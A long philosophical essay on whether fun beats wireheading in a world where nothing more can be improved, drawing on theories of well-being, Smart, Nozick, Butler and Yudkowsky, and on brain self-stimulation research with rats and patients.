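# Fun and Wireheading When Nothing One Does Changes the World

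## What is the question, and why does it arise only when nothing outside is at stake?

Wireheading is the production of pleasure or reward by acting directly on the mechanism that generates it, bypassing the activities that normally cause it. The word goes back to experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, describes an agent with a counter in its head that registers how satisfied it is. When something reaches in and turns the counter up, the agent becomes very satisfied, although nothing it was aiming at has happened. This description fits animals, people and machines.

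The usual objection to wireheading is that someone who can get all the reward there is by pressing a button has little motive left to look after a job, a body or a family. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife and others close to him, and he cares about those things now. This is a good reason, but it depends on his having a body and a wife he could neglect.

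Suppose instead that the world is already as good as effort can make it, so nobody needs to do anything for practical reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a solved world. Wireheading might then leave nobody worse off. People could still climb mountains, play chess and prove theorems for fun. The question is whether that would be any better than wireheading, or only a slower way to get the same pleasure.

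### Fun, value and well-being

Fun here means enjoyable engagement in an activity for its own sake, typically with challenge, novelty or play. This is partly a stipulation, because there is no agreed definition. Oh (2022), writing on fun and consumption, knew of no accepted formal definition of having fun, and treats it as distinct from being happy. Field (2022), in *Is Fun a Matter of Grammar?*, points out that people enjoy some activities they would not call fun, which makes it harder to treat fun as one particular feeling.

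People also disagree about where fun ends and wireheading begins. A post on the online forum LessWrong, *natural wireheadings formal request*, calls sex, eating, dancing and wood-carving "natural wireheadings" because they please without setting challenges of increasing complexity. By the definition above, these activities are not wireheading, however easy they are, because a wirehead gets a pleasure without doing what usually causes it, while a dancer gets it by dancing.

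Something has terminal value for a person if she values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if she values it for what it brings about. (Philosophers more often write "intrinsic".) Wealth is the standard example of an instrumental good, and appears as one in Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Something with instrumental value can also come to have terminal value. Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, holds that evolution gave people a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, and that people now explore for the sake of exploring.

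Well-being is whatever is good *for* a person as an end in itself, as opposed to good for others or morally good. Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds in 1984, and most philosophers still use his classification, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader one.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, friendship and knowledge are good for a person only for the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent.

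According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are in fact fulfilled. Someone who wants to write a great novel but only hallucinates having written one has an unfulfilled desire, however pleased she is.

According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge or achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Critics find this élitist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes one reply, a hybrid theory in which the listed goods count only when the person also wants or enjoys them.

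The first two theories, hedonism and desire theory, are hard to separate if pleasure is just any experience that the person wants to continue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A wirehead presumably does want her experience to continue, but she may lack everything else she wanted before she started wireheading.

### Three ways of having no further effect

"Nothing she does has any further effect" can mean at least three things, and how well the neglect objection works depends on which is meant. $W(x)$ is how good the world outside the agent is if she does $x$.

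The agent may be sealed off, perhaps as the only mind in a region that no signal can leave. Then $W(x)$ has the same value for every $x$, but that value could be high or low. She may know that millions of people outside are suffering, and her inability to reach them is the only reason she isn't neglecting them.

The world may instead be solved, in which case she can affect a great deal, but nothing she does would raise $W$ above its current level. She can still lower it, for example by setting fire to a hospital or by dropping out of the lives of people who like having her around.

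Or it may only be that her present options affect nobody else. If she is choosing between a crossword and a nap, $W(\text{crossword}) = W(\text{nap})$. But if a neighbour is ill, she could also visit, and the visit has a higher $W$ than either. This is the weakest reading and probably the most common in ordinary talk ("I'm not hurting anyone"). It does not answer the neglect objection, since neglect consists in leaving the visit out of the options she considers.

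Other people are part of the external world, so a wirehead with friends still affects it. Her friends lose her company and may be upset. If the solved world was at its best partly because she was somebody's friend, then her withdrawal makes it worse, and the old objection to wireheading applies again.

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. He stipulates that others can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay out to serve them. In a 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, again so that nobody has to refuse in order to help others.

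The stipulation that nothing outside is at stake fits some theories of well-being better than others. A friend who cares only about how his life feels loses nothing if he has a perfect copy of her company in his own tank. But if desire theory is right, a friend who wants her rather than a copy does lose something, even if he never finds out. So the claim that her wireheading leaves nobody worse off partly depends on hedonism, unless one assumes that her friends do not mind. The case that avoids this problem is a solved world with the extra assumption that her choice makes nobody else better or worse off.

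### The mathematician and the full library

Suppose a mathematician lives in such a world, where the library already holds every proof that anyone would ever care to look up. She has a free year and four ways to spend it.

(a) She can prove a theorem herself, without looking it up.

(b) She can stimulate pleasure that is not about anything. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, another LessWrong post, describes roughly this kind of machine, a variation on Nozick's that delivers "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life.

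(c) She can take a pill that gives the feeling of discovery. It seems to her that she has just seen why something must be true, but the feeling isn't about any particular claim.

(d) She can enter a simulation. The study, the blackboard and the admiring colleagues are unreal, but her reasoning can still be real. If the machine supplies only the surroundings and she does the thinking, she really proves the theorem. If the machine scripts her thinking too, she feels that each line follows from the last whether or not it does. Nozick's own example is of the scripted kind, with neuropsychologists stimulating the brain so that one thinks and feels one is writing a great novel.

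Mathematics is a good example because of that last option. A proof worked out inside a simulation is still a proof, even though a simulated mountain is not a mountain.

Mathematics is also a good example because people used to have an excellent reason to do it besides enjoyment. In *Utilitarianism for and against*, the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1973) asks why a hedonist should prefer the pleasures of poetry or mathematics to those of pushpin, a children's game. His first answer is that poetry and mathematics are more "fecund", Bentham's word for pleasures that lead to further pleasures. Smart argues that the progress of mankind depends on the progress of mathematics, so even the most hedonistic schoolmaster would rather see his boys enjoying mathematics than marbles.

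In the mathematician's world, that answer is no longer available, because there is no more mathematical progress to make. Nozick describes a similar case, a "result machine" that produces in the world any result one would have produced oneself. The library amounts to a result machine that finished running before she was born, so she cannot choose (a) in order to make a difference.

Smart considers whether we prefer the higher pleasures only because they are useful, so that a contented sheep is, in itself, as good as a contented philosopher. He finds this hard to accept, because the ideal policy would then be to shrink the human population by contraception and keep just enough people to look after many millions of placid sheep. He also asks why a contented fish or beetle would not do just as well. He suspects that most of his readers intrinsically prefer complex and intellectual pleasures,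 which he thinks is unsurprising in a species that owes its survival to intelligence. But he allows that people can differ here in "ultimate attitude", with no further fact that could settle the disagreement.

### The same choice in numbers

Let total value be $V = W + G$, where $W$ is the state of the world and $G$ is the agent's own good. Suppose a year of contentless bliss gives the mathematician 10, a year of fun gives her 6, and in an unsolved world her absence makes everyone else worse off by 20.

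| | World ($W$) | Her own good ($G$) | Total ($V$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved world, fun | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Unsolved world, bliss | −20 | 10 | −10 |
| Solved world, fun | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Solved world, bliss | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Fun wins easily in the first pair and loses in the second, although fun itself is the same in both. It won the first pair because of somebody else's 20.

If neglect does harm $c$, fun is better than bliss only when $6 > 10 - c$, or $c > 4$. So on these figures bliss becomes better well before the world is perfect, and there must be plenty of evenings in the present world when a person's absence harms others by less than 4. In a solved world nobody can appeal to $c$, so anyone who prefers fun has to say what is good about fun itself.

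The result also depends on what $G$ includes. The 10 and the 6 measure pleasure, so bliss wins if only pleasure counts toward the agent's own good. If achievement also counts, and proving the theorem is worth another 5, then fun scores 11 and wins in a solved world too. A desire theorist could get a similar result by counting the mathematician's satisfied desire to prove the theorem.

However, a fixed bonus of 5 no longer matters if the bliss rises from 10 to 100. Anyone who thinks that no amount of contentless pleasure could outweigh the proof needs something other than addition. Smart roughly sketches an alternative. He suggests that for Mill, pleasantness works like $x$ in the product $x \times y \times z$, where the other factors are other qualities of the experience. For Moore, who thought that states such as acquiring knowledge had value apart from their pleasantness, it works more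 like $x$ in $(x+1) \times y \times z$.

If bliss with no content has $y = 0$, it has no value on either formula, however intense it is. The formulas disagree about a proof that the mathematician works through without enjoying it. With $x = 0$, it is worthless on Mill's formula but still worth $y \times z$ on Moore's. Smart calls all this "only a very rough analogy", and it would be a mistake to rely on the arithmetic, but the comparison does show that a defender of fun has to say how pleasure combines with other goods, as well as what those goods are.

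### The argument for taking the reward directly

Without the numbers, the case against fun goes like this:

1. The objection to wireheading was that the wirehead neglects the world.
2. In a solved world the wirehead neglects nothing.
3. So only the agent's own states are left to choose between.
4. People want fun only for its reward, as the hungry want food.
5. So an agent in a solved world should take the reward directly.

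Premise 1 is true of Hibbard's objection but not of everyone's. Nozick had set aside the duty to help others when he declined to plug into the experience machine, so his reasons were not about neglecting others. One of them was that people want to do things, not only to have the experience of doing them.

The step to 3 is more questionable than it looks. Even if no state of the world outside the mathematician depends on her choice, whether she worked the theorem out or took a pill is a fact about how she reached her current state. Two people could end the year with identical memories and equal satisfaction even though only one of them had proved anything. Someone who cares about this difference has a preference over histories, which is a preference about how things come about and not only about the state in which they end. The formula $V = W + G$ has no obvious place for such a preference.

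One could try to include history by counting "having proved the theorem herself" as a state. Smart rejects a similar move in his account of utilitarianism. He says that if "the state of having just kept a promise" may count as a consequence, then somebody who keeps promises simply because they are promises would be a utilitarian, and the word would no longer mean anything. This is a reason to restrict what we call "utilitarian", but it gives no reason to think that histories do not matter.

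The argument depends mostly on premise 4, a claim about human motivation that could be false, or true of only some kinds of fun.

Smart comes close to making the whole argument. He imagines a bald "voluptuary of the future" with electrodes protruding from his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. He asks whether ethical planning should end up here, answers "Surely not", and looks for the reason. The pleasure might spoil later pleasures, as overindulgence often does, but it need not, because the electrode short-circuits the usual bodily machinery. Everyone might lose interest in everything else and the human race might die out, so Smart supposes that this doesn't happen. The electrode operator does his full share at the office or the factory, then comes home to a few contented hours at the switch. Medicine, engineering and agriculture may even be perfected to the point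 that most people can spend most of their time this way without hunger or disease. Smart asks whether this would be the millennium towards which humanity has been striving, and concludes that the pure hedonist would have to say it was.

Smart does not quite say so himself. He has no doubt that the operator would be contented and enjoying himself. But to call someone happy is partly to express a favourable attitude to his condition, and people now are not contented at the *prospect* of becoming electrode operators. That explains why readers hesitate to call the operator happy. This hesitation may not be a reason to avoid the switch, since by Smart's own account it might soon disappear.

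Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes imaginary aliens with no fear of repetition who might "collapse themselves into orgasmium", the forum's word for a mind, or mere matter, arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible and do nothing else. A reader commenting under the essay sees no reason not to do the same, "at least after our other utilitarian obligations" are complete. The comment combines premises 2 to 5, that the world comes first and that once nothing more needs doing for it, pleasure is all that is left to pursue. But the reader's example of an obligation is preventing suffering elsewhere in the multiverse, and by that standard the world may never count as solved. Such a person would be released by being cut off from the suffering, which is much sadder than being released because the suffering has ended.

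*Against Against Boredom* supports the same conclusion with a small model. An agent tries to increase some quantity, and feels pleasure when its actions raise the quantity and pain when they lower it. Once the quantity reaches its maximum, it stops changing, so the reward stays at zero and the agent is infinitely bored. But the reward doesn't have to be zero there. If we add a constant $c$ to it (here not the cost of neglect), the agent at its maximum feels endless bliss if $c$ is positive and endless suffering if $c$ is negative. While the agent could still increase the quantity, changes in reward guided its actions. Once it can't, the level of its feeling can be set freely, and it is not obvious why anyone would set it below the highest level or insist on earning it by playing games.

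Yudkowsky opposes orgasmium, but he concedes that fun with nothing left to teach is no better than the button. In *Complex Novelty* he considers someone who is down to carving table legs for pleasure. The 162,329th leg teaches the carver nothing that the previous 162,328 did not, and at that point, he says, one might as well lie motionless on a pillow having fantastic orgasms. The library holds every proof, but the mathematician has read very few of them, so she is not in that position yet.

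## What does direct stimulation of the brain's reward system give a person?

The comparison between a year of bliss and a year of mathematics assumed that direct stimulation feels better than proving theorems. The evidence for this begins with a study of fifteen rats.

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, gave rats a lever that sent a current through electrodes in their own brains. They had been studying sleep, and came on the effect by accident when one rat kept going back to the part of its cage where it had received the current. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat then had three hours a day with the lever connected and half an hour with it disconnected. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those in which the rat pressed at least once. These are some of the results,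 from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for students:

| Electrode site | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
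| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area lies in the middle of the brain, just above the hypothalamus. The two rats in the last row pressed the lever only when it did nothing, so they probably disliked the current.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, counted how often rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains. They pressed about 200 times an hour when the electrode was at the front of the forebrain, often about 5,000 times when it was in the posterior hypothalamus, and up to 7,000 times when it was in part of the midbrain. One rat with a hypothalamic electrode pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

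Olds wondered whether the rats sought the current or whether being in a small box with a pedal just made them press compulsively. So he made them run a maze for the current. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, took over 100 seconds on day one and 12 seconds on day four. He also put an electrified grid between two levers. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks to reach brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for a day endured to reach food.

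Some electrodes were less compelling. One rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had all day. Olds interpreted this as genuine satiation, which he never saw with hypothalamic electrodes.

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats a limited time each day to press for either food or stimulation. Some rats spent that time on stimulation and starved. The time limit makes the result a little less strange, because the rats could not eat at any other hour. Still, they gave up a day's food for a short session of stimulation, and did so again the next day.

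### What the patients reported

*Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes a 24-year-old man, known as B-19, with epilepsy and suicidal depression. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to let the psychiatrist Robert Heath put electrodes in his brain. Heath hoped to make him heterosexual. For limited periods, Heath also let him press a button to stimulate his own septal area. He pressed it 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. He protested each time Heath took it away.

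Heath wrote that B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, and Moan and Heath add euphoria and relaxation. But in the BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 keeps pressing the button without expressing delight, and Heath wonders whether B-19 is just poor at expressing his feelings. Gizmodo reports that the psychologist Kent Berridge reviewed the records in 2004 and doubted that B-19 had enjoyed himself as much as people assumed.

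The rate at which B-19 pressed the button is some reason to doubt that the stimulation felt very good, but a weaker one than it seems. If the 1,500 presses also took three hours, he pressed about once every seven seconds, which a really good button should not require. But in Olds's apparatus the current stopped after half a second, however long the rat stood on the pedal. If B-19's button also gave short pulses, he would have had to keep pressing even if he was having a wonderful time.

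Neither Heath's list of pleasant feelings nor the depressed man's lack of visible delight is strong evidence. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of working without controls and reading what he wanted into the data, and a severely depressed man might not look delighted even when something pleases him.

The other well-known patient was a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) reports that the electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, also gave her erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length. She set the current to 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm. At her worst, she did this all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed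 a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, then soon demanded it back. In later years she had frequent anxiety attacks and otherwise did almost nothing.

*Physical Control of the Mind*, by the implant researcher José Delgado, describes a similar feeling of approaching something without reaching it. A man with narcolepsy had a portable stimulator for 17 weeks, with buttons for several points in his brain. He most often used the button for the septal area, which made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could not reach it.

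Other patients seem simply to have felt better. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews studies of severe pain in which weak septal stimulation eased the pain and stronger stimulation brought well-being and relaxation, although one researcher also noted flushing and nausea. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of switching his electrode off and on because it gave him a "morphine like" sensation. Electrodes can please people, but apart from Heath's description of B-19's euphoria, the reports on these patients describe nothing close to the bliss in the thought experiments.

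### Wanting and liking

Berridge and his colleagues explain compulsive pressing by distinguishing wanting, the pull toward a reward, from liking, the pleasure taken in it. These two brain processes usually go together, but if a current produces mostly wanting, an animal may press thousands of times for something it hardly enjoys.

Rats can't say what they enjoy, so researchers measure wanting by how much effort an animal will make to get something, and liking by its facial expressions, according to *On the physiology of jouissance*. Rats and human infants lick their lips rhythmically at sugar water and gape at bitter water. These expressions depend on the animal's needs as well as on the taste. Rats normally gape at water saltier than the sea, but rats short of salt lick their lips at it, and people short of salt say they find it pleasant.

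Many researchers had thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, was the pleasure signal. In 1989 Berridge, Venier and Robinson tested rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine to a toxin and had stopped eating. If dopamine produced pleasure, these rats should no longer have enjoyed sugar. But when the experimenters put sugar solution straight into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do. They still liked sugar, but they would not go and get it, even to avoid starving.

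Electrodes have also produced the opposite case, wanting without extra liking. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat that ate when current was applied to its lateral hypothalamus would also press a lever at a high rate to get that current. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein tested whether the current made rats eat by making food taste better. The rats did not lick their lips more at sugar while the current was on, as they would have if it tasted better, so the current made them eat without making them like the food more.

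The current could still have felt pleasant, since a rat could enjoy it while its food tasted the same as ever. But the experiment removes the best reason for thinking the current is pleasant, which was that the animal works for it. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, mice learned to press a lever that made their own dopamine neurons fire, and showed no sign of having had enough. Rats can like sugar without dopamine, so tireless pressing can come from stimulating a system that liking does not seem to need.

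People's brains probably work in much the same way. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, hold that humans and other animals largely share the circuits for pleasure and reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that when people take L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, their ratings of pleasure do not go up. Dopamine surges do track how much people want more of a drug. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) reviews studies in which blocking dopamine reduced people's desire for cocaine or food but not their ratings of its pleasures.

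Wanting and liking do not always separate so cleanly. In *Effects of methamphetamine on two measures of reward*, Molla, DeBrosse and colleagues (2025) gave 88 healthy adults 20 mg of methamphetamine in one session and a placebo in another, without telling them which was which. The drug, which enhances dopamine function, made them euphoric, so stimulants can bring pleasure as well as craving. But methamphetamine also releases other messengers, such as noradrenaline, so the result does not show that dopamine itself signals pleasure. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats wanting without liking as a departure from the norm that at least often comes from artificial interference with dopamine. An electrode is also artificial interference, so a wirehead may still want the stimulation without liking it.

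Recent studies of brain stimulation in people give more reason to doubt that it simply produces pleasure. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who received subthalamic nucleus stimulation together with L-DOPA. In the first weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Over time, this broad enthusiasm narrowed to a persistent shopping addiction. She seems to have felt real pleasure at first, but the lasting effect was on what she wanted.

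*Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* (2025) includes a test of three patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, often called the brain's reward centre. The patients had to learn which option was rewarded more often. They chose it less often with the current on than with it off, and their sensitivity to reward fell. *Emerging neuromodulation treatments for opioid and stimulant use disorders* (2025) describes a leading theory that would explain this result, in which high-frequency stimulation works like a reversible lesion. The current may disable the tissue for as long as it is on. Surgeons have tried such electrodes as a treatment for addiction, and *Rewiring reward in addiction* (2026) reviews the human evidence.

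### What compulsive pressing is evidence of

"Reward" can mean reinforcement or pleasure here. In psychology, a reinforcer is whatever makes an animal repeat what it just did, and the title of Olds and Milner's paper refers only to reinforcement. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits them with bringing pleasure into the brain, and most people have since read the result that way. But a current that strengthens lever-pressing need not feel good. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, it may only cause a craving, which leads to the frantic pressing.

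The argument for taking the reward directly works only if the reward is the pleasant kind. A mathematician who pressed a button 1,500 times in an afternoon might get less pleasure than she would from a proof. If the bliss scored as a 10 could be a 3, even a strict hedonist might do better to choose fun in a solved world. Smart had no doubt that his electrode operator would enjoy himself, but the evidence from rats and patients does not justify that much confidence.

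How much fun something is can also differ from how much a person wants to do it. In *Are wireheads happy?*, Yvain recalls loving every second of writing a novel but never getting past the second chapter, because he could not make himself sit down and start. Pringles were nowhere near his favourite food, but after eating one he badly wanted another. An observer who judged his pleasures by his behaviour would have concluded that he enjoyed Pringles more than writing.

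### The wirehead that the argument needs

Someone who thinks bliss is better than fun can reply that they have in mind a different wirehead from B-19, one who feels liking instead of craving, whose pleasure does not fade with use, and whose device does no harm. (Two subjects in one of Heath's studies died of brain abscesses after the implantation, according to The New York Review of Books.) Nobody has built such a device, but we can assume one for the sake of a philosophical argument, just as we assume a solved world.

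Some evidence suggests that certain brain sites specifically control liking. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, report one such site, called a hedonic hotspot, where tiny injections of substances including an opioid strengthen rats' liking reactions to sucrose. However, the injections made an already pleasant taste more pleasant. This does not show that stimulation can produce pleasure when there is nothing to enjoy, which would be impossible if pleasure is always bound to some activity or object.

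Suppose stimulation could produce liking without wanting. According to Berridge, liking by itself is just a triggered state of feeling, with no object of desire and no motivation to get more. So the idealised wirehead, unlike a rat at a lever, would have no urge to press anything, and she might not even protest if somebody unplugged her.

This is awkward for anyone who defines pleasure as an experience that the person wants to continue. On that definition, an idealised wirehead's bliss might not count as pleasure, while B-19's buzz would, even if he hardly enjoyed it. The definition can perhaps survive if "wants" refers to a considered desire rather than an urge. The woman with the thalamic electrode had both, and they conflicted. She demanded the stimulator back, but she also wanted someone to keep it from her. An idealised wirehead could have a considered desire for her bliss to continue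 without feeling any urge, but only if she had enough of a mind to consider things.

How much of a mind pleasure requires is unclear. Lip-licking requires very little, since in 1978 Grill and Norgren got it from rats whose forebrains they had disconnected from the rest of the brain. But a facial reaction is not the same as a feeling, and *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* distinguishes core liking reactions, which may be unconscious, from the conscious pleasure a person can report. *Can they Feel?* considers whether patients who cannot communicate but have some hidden awareness can have pleasure in the ordinary sense, a subjective feeling of niceness. On a hedonist view, a wirehead's year can be good for her only if she is aware enough to have that feeling. She may not need memory, language or any idea of who she is.

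If the mathematician doesn't need her memory and reasoning to feel the pleasure, an engineer could switch them off for the year without lowering the 10. A sheep with the same device might then have just as good a year. Hedonists can accept this, but anyone who objected to Smart's millions of placid sheep has the same reason to object here. If pleasure does need a fuller mind, she will probably remember the theorem she meant to prove, and on a desire theory, her unfulfilled desire to prove it still counts against the year.

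### Could better engineering remove the defects?

The essay *Wireheading Done Right* treats the failures so far as design problems. Drugs fail because of two kinds of negative feedback. Each dose has less effect than the last, and the effect reverses when the drug wears off, so too much of a calming drug leaves a person anxious and too much of a stimulant leaves her depressed. According to the essay, electrodes apparently avoid both. Olds's rats fit this claim, since they kept pressing at the same rate for months. The woman with the thalamic electrode fits it less well, because she kept trying to get more current and developed anxiety attacks.

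Electrodes can still produce compulsion. According to the essay, people feel compelled to press the button when they are suffering, but can leave it alone when they already feel good. Both of the well-known patients were suffering, she from chronic pain and he from suicidal depression, so they may be a poor guide to what a healthy person would do in a solved world. However, the rats in Olds's grid experiment were healthy and well fed.

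Some kinds of euphoria pose a harder problem because they change what people care about. The essay describes methamphetamine users who spend tens of hours on one repetitive pleasure, such as a game or pornography, because the drug reinforces whatever they are doing. The Parkinson's patient's shopping looks like another example. Blocking the pathways by which euphoria alters motivation would be one remedy, but nobody yet knows how to do this safely. Even then, according to the essay, the present moment might become so absorbing that a person could no longer identify with her future self or save for retirement.

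Nobody needs to save for retirement in a solved world, but the mathematician may still lose her other interests if she uses the button. If the engineers fail to prevent this, her contentment after a year will not show that she chose well, because the button will have changed what she cares about. If they succeed, she will still care about the theorem at the end of the year and may decide to spend the next one proving it.

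## Is fun a feeling that could be had without the activity?

*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* recounts a disagreement about option (c), the pill that gives the feeling of discovery. Yudkowsky heard the futurist Greg Stock argue that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told Stock afterwards that such pills were probably possible, but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that they would be so much more fun than scientific work that the work couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible too, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one. Stock seemed surprised by this, which Yudkowsky hadn't expected.

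A reader commenting under the essay doubts that the pill would work, because the mind would look for its accomplishment and find nothing. That could well happen with a crude pill. A better one might stop the mind from looking or supply a false memory of the accomplishment, but Yudkowsky would presumably refuse that pill too, since he says he wouldn't enter a simulation full of mindless imitations of people even if he could take a pill to forget about it afterwards.

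People may want more than the feeling of discovery without having good reason to. Yudkowsky's refusal is evidence that at least one person wants more, but Stock could accept this and still think the refusal was a mistake, like a child's refusal to taste a food he would love.

Yudkowsky's arguments are mostly about wanting. People tend to do what makes them happy, but it doesn't follow that happiness is their only reason for doing it. If he gets a headache while writing a blog post and takes an ibuprofen, he feels less pain, but that need not be his most important reason for taking it. All value reduces to happiness only if nothing else ever counts in a decision, which is a hard standard to meet.

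Another reader replies that if Yudkowsky values something other people don't, valuing it must make him happy, so happiness is his final reason. But if "happiness" means whatever a person ultimately acts for, refusing the pill also serves Yudkowsky's happiness, and Stock has nothing better to offer him. The reader disagrees with Yudkowsky only if "happiness" means a feeling, and in that case the reader's claim could be false.

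Yudkowsky reports an intuition that full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. He thinks joy isn't enough without the discovery, and he wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screensaver in a closed room where nobody ever saw them.

The word "full" allows joy without a discovery to have some value. Suppose such joy has a fraction $f$ of the value it would have with a discovery. If proving the theorem gives the mathematician 6 units of joy and the pill gives her $P$, the pill is better when $fP > 6$. With $f = 1/2$, a pill that gives 10 units is worse than the proof, but one that gives 14 is better. Stock did say the pills would be much better. Someone who would refuse them at any strength has to say that joy in a false discovery is worth nothing, or that no amount of it can make up for the missing discovery.

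### Butler on hunger

One premise of the argument for taking the reward directly is that people want fun only for its reward, as hungry people want food. This comparison is strange, because a hungry person wants food and need not be thinking about reward at all.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and moral philosopher, argued in the eleventh of his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that each appetite aims at some external thing, and that pleasure comes from attaining it. Hunger, for example, aims at food. If people had no appetite for food, eating would please them no more than swallowing a stone. So the desire for food has to exist before satisfying it can bring any pleasure, and it can't just be a desire for that pleasure.

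The mathematician is in a similar position if she enjoys finishing the proof because she wanted to know why the theorem is true. If she had never cared about that, finishing it would have given her almost no pleasure.

Butler's argument doesn't cover every pleasure. A smell in the street can please somebody who had no desire for it beforehand. If an electrode can produce liking directly, it also does so without satisfying a desire. So the argument doesn't show that bliss about nothing is impossible.

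People can also desire pleasure as such. A diner who is no longer hungry orders dessert, and another skips lunch in order to enjoy dinner more. Butler accepted this, and called the general desire for one's own happiness self-love. The mathematician could want both to prove the theorem and to have a pleasant year. Both desires might lead her to work on the proof if she had no better source of pleasure. If she had a button that gave her more pleasure, she would still have reason to work on the proof out of curiosity, but she may want to press the button out of self-love. Butler shows that these desires are different, but not which one she should act on.

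A desire for something other than pleasure can still come from looking for pleasure. Someone may take up chess because she is bored and hopes to enjoy it, and within a month she badly wants to win. Her desire to win is real, but she has it because she was looking for pleasure. A hedonist can say the same about the desire for a theorem. Butler's argument rules out the claim that people want nothing but pleasure, but it leaves open the weaker claim that only the pleasure makes it good for people to get what they want. That weaker claim would support the case for the button almost as well.

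### What kind of thing pleasure is

Whether a device could give the mathematician the pleasure of proving a theorem without the proof depends partly on what pleasure is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* describes a "simple picture" of pleasure as a uniform feature of momentary experience that is obviously good in itself. This picture was widely accepted in the nineteenth century and widely rejected in the twentieth. Its core claim is that pleasure needs nothing much longer than the moment to exist. If so, the proof is only a cause of the pleasure, and something else could cause it instead.

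Philosophers have had trouble finding this uniform feature. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick could not detect any constant feeling in his own pleasures, so he defined pleasures as experiences that seem desirable in themselves while one is having them. Pleasure also cannot be a sensation like sweetness, since the same sweet taste is more pleasant to a hungry person than to a full one. But this only shows that the pleasure is different from the taste, so a device might still produce the pleasure without the taste. Moods are some evidence that it could, because a person meditating or listening to music can feel good without feeling good about anything she could name.

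The philosopher Fred Feldman (2004) rejects the simple picture and holds that pleasure is an attitude toward something, which need not involve any feeling. On this view, the mathematician is pleased that she has proved the theorem, much as she might believe that she has. The pill can also make her pleased in this sense, but about a discovery that never happened. Bliss without content is harder to fit into this view, because it would have to consist in being pleased about one's own sensations, which would then be its content.

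An attitude view can explain why a hedonist might prefer the proof to the pill. Feldman describes a form of hedonism in which pleasure taken in something true counts for more than pleasure taken in something false. This gives the result Yudkowsky wants, but it makes the view less purely hedonistic, since two people who felt exactly the same could then differ in how well their lives were going.

Aristotle gives two accounts of pleasure in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and on either one a person can't have pleasure without doing something. In book 7, he calls pleasure an unimpeded activity of a natural state. In book 10, he says that pleasure perfects an activity as an end that comes on top of it, like the bloom on people in the flower of youth (both quoted in Price 2017).

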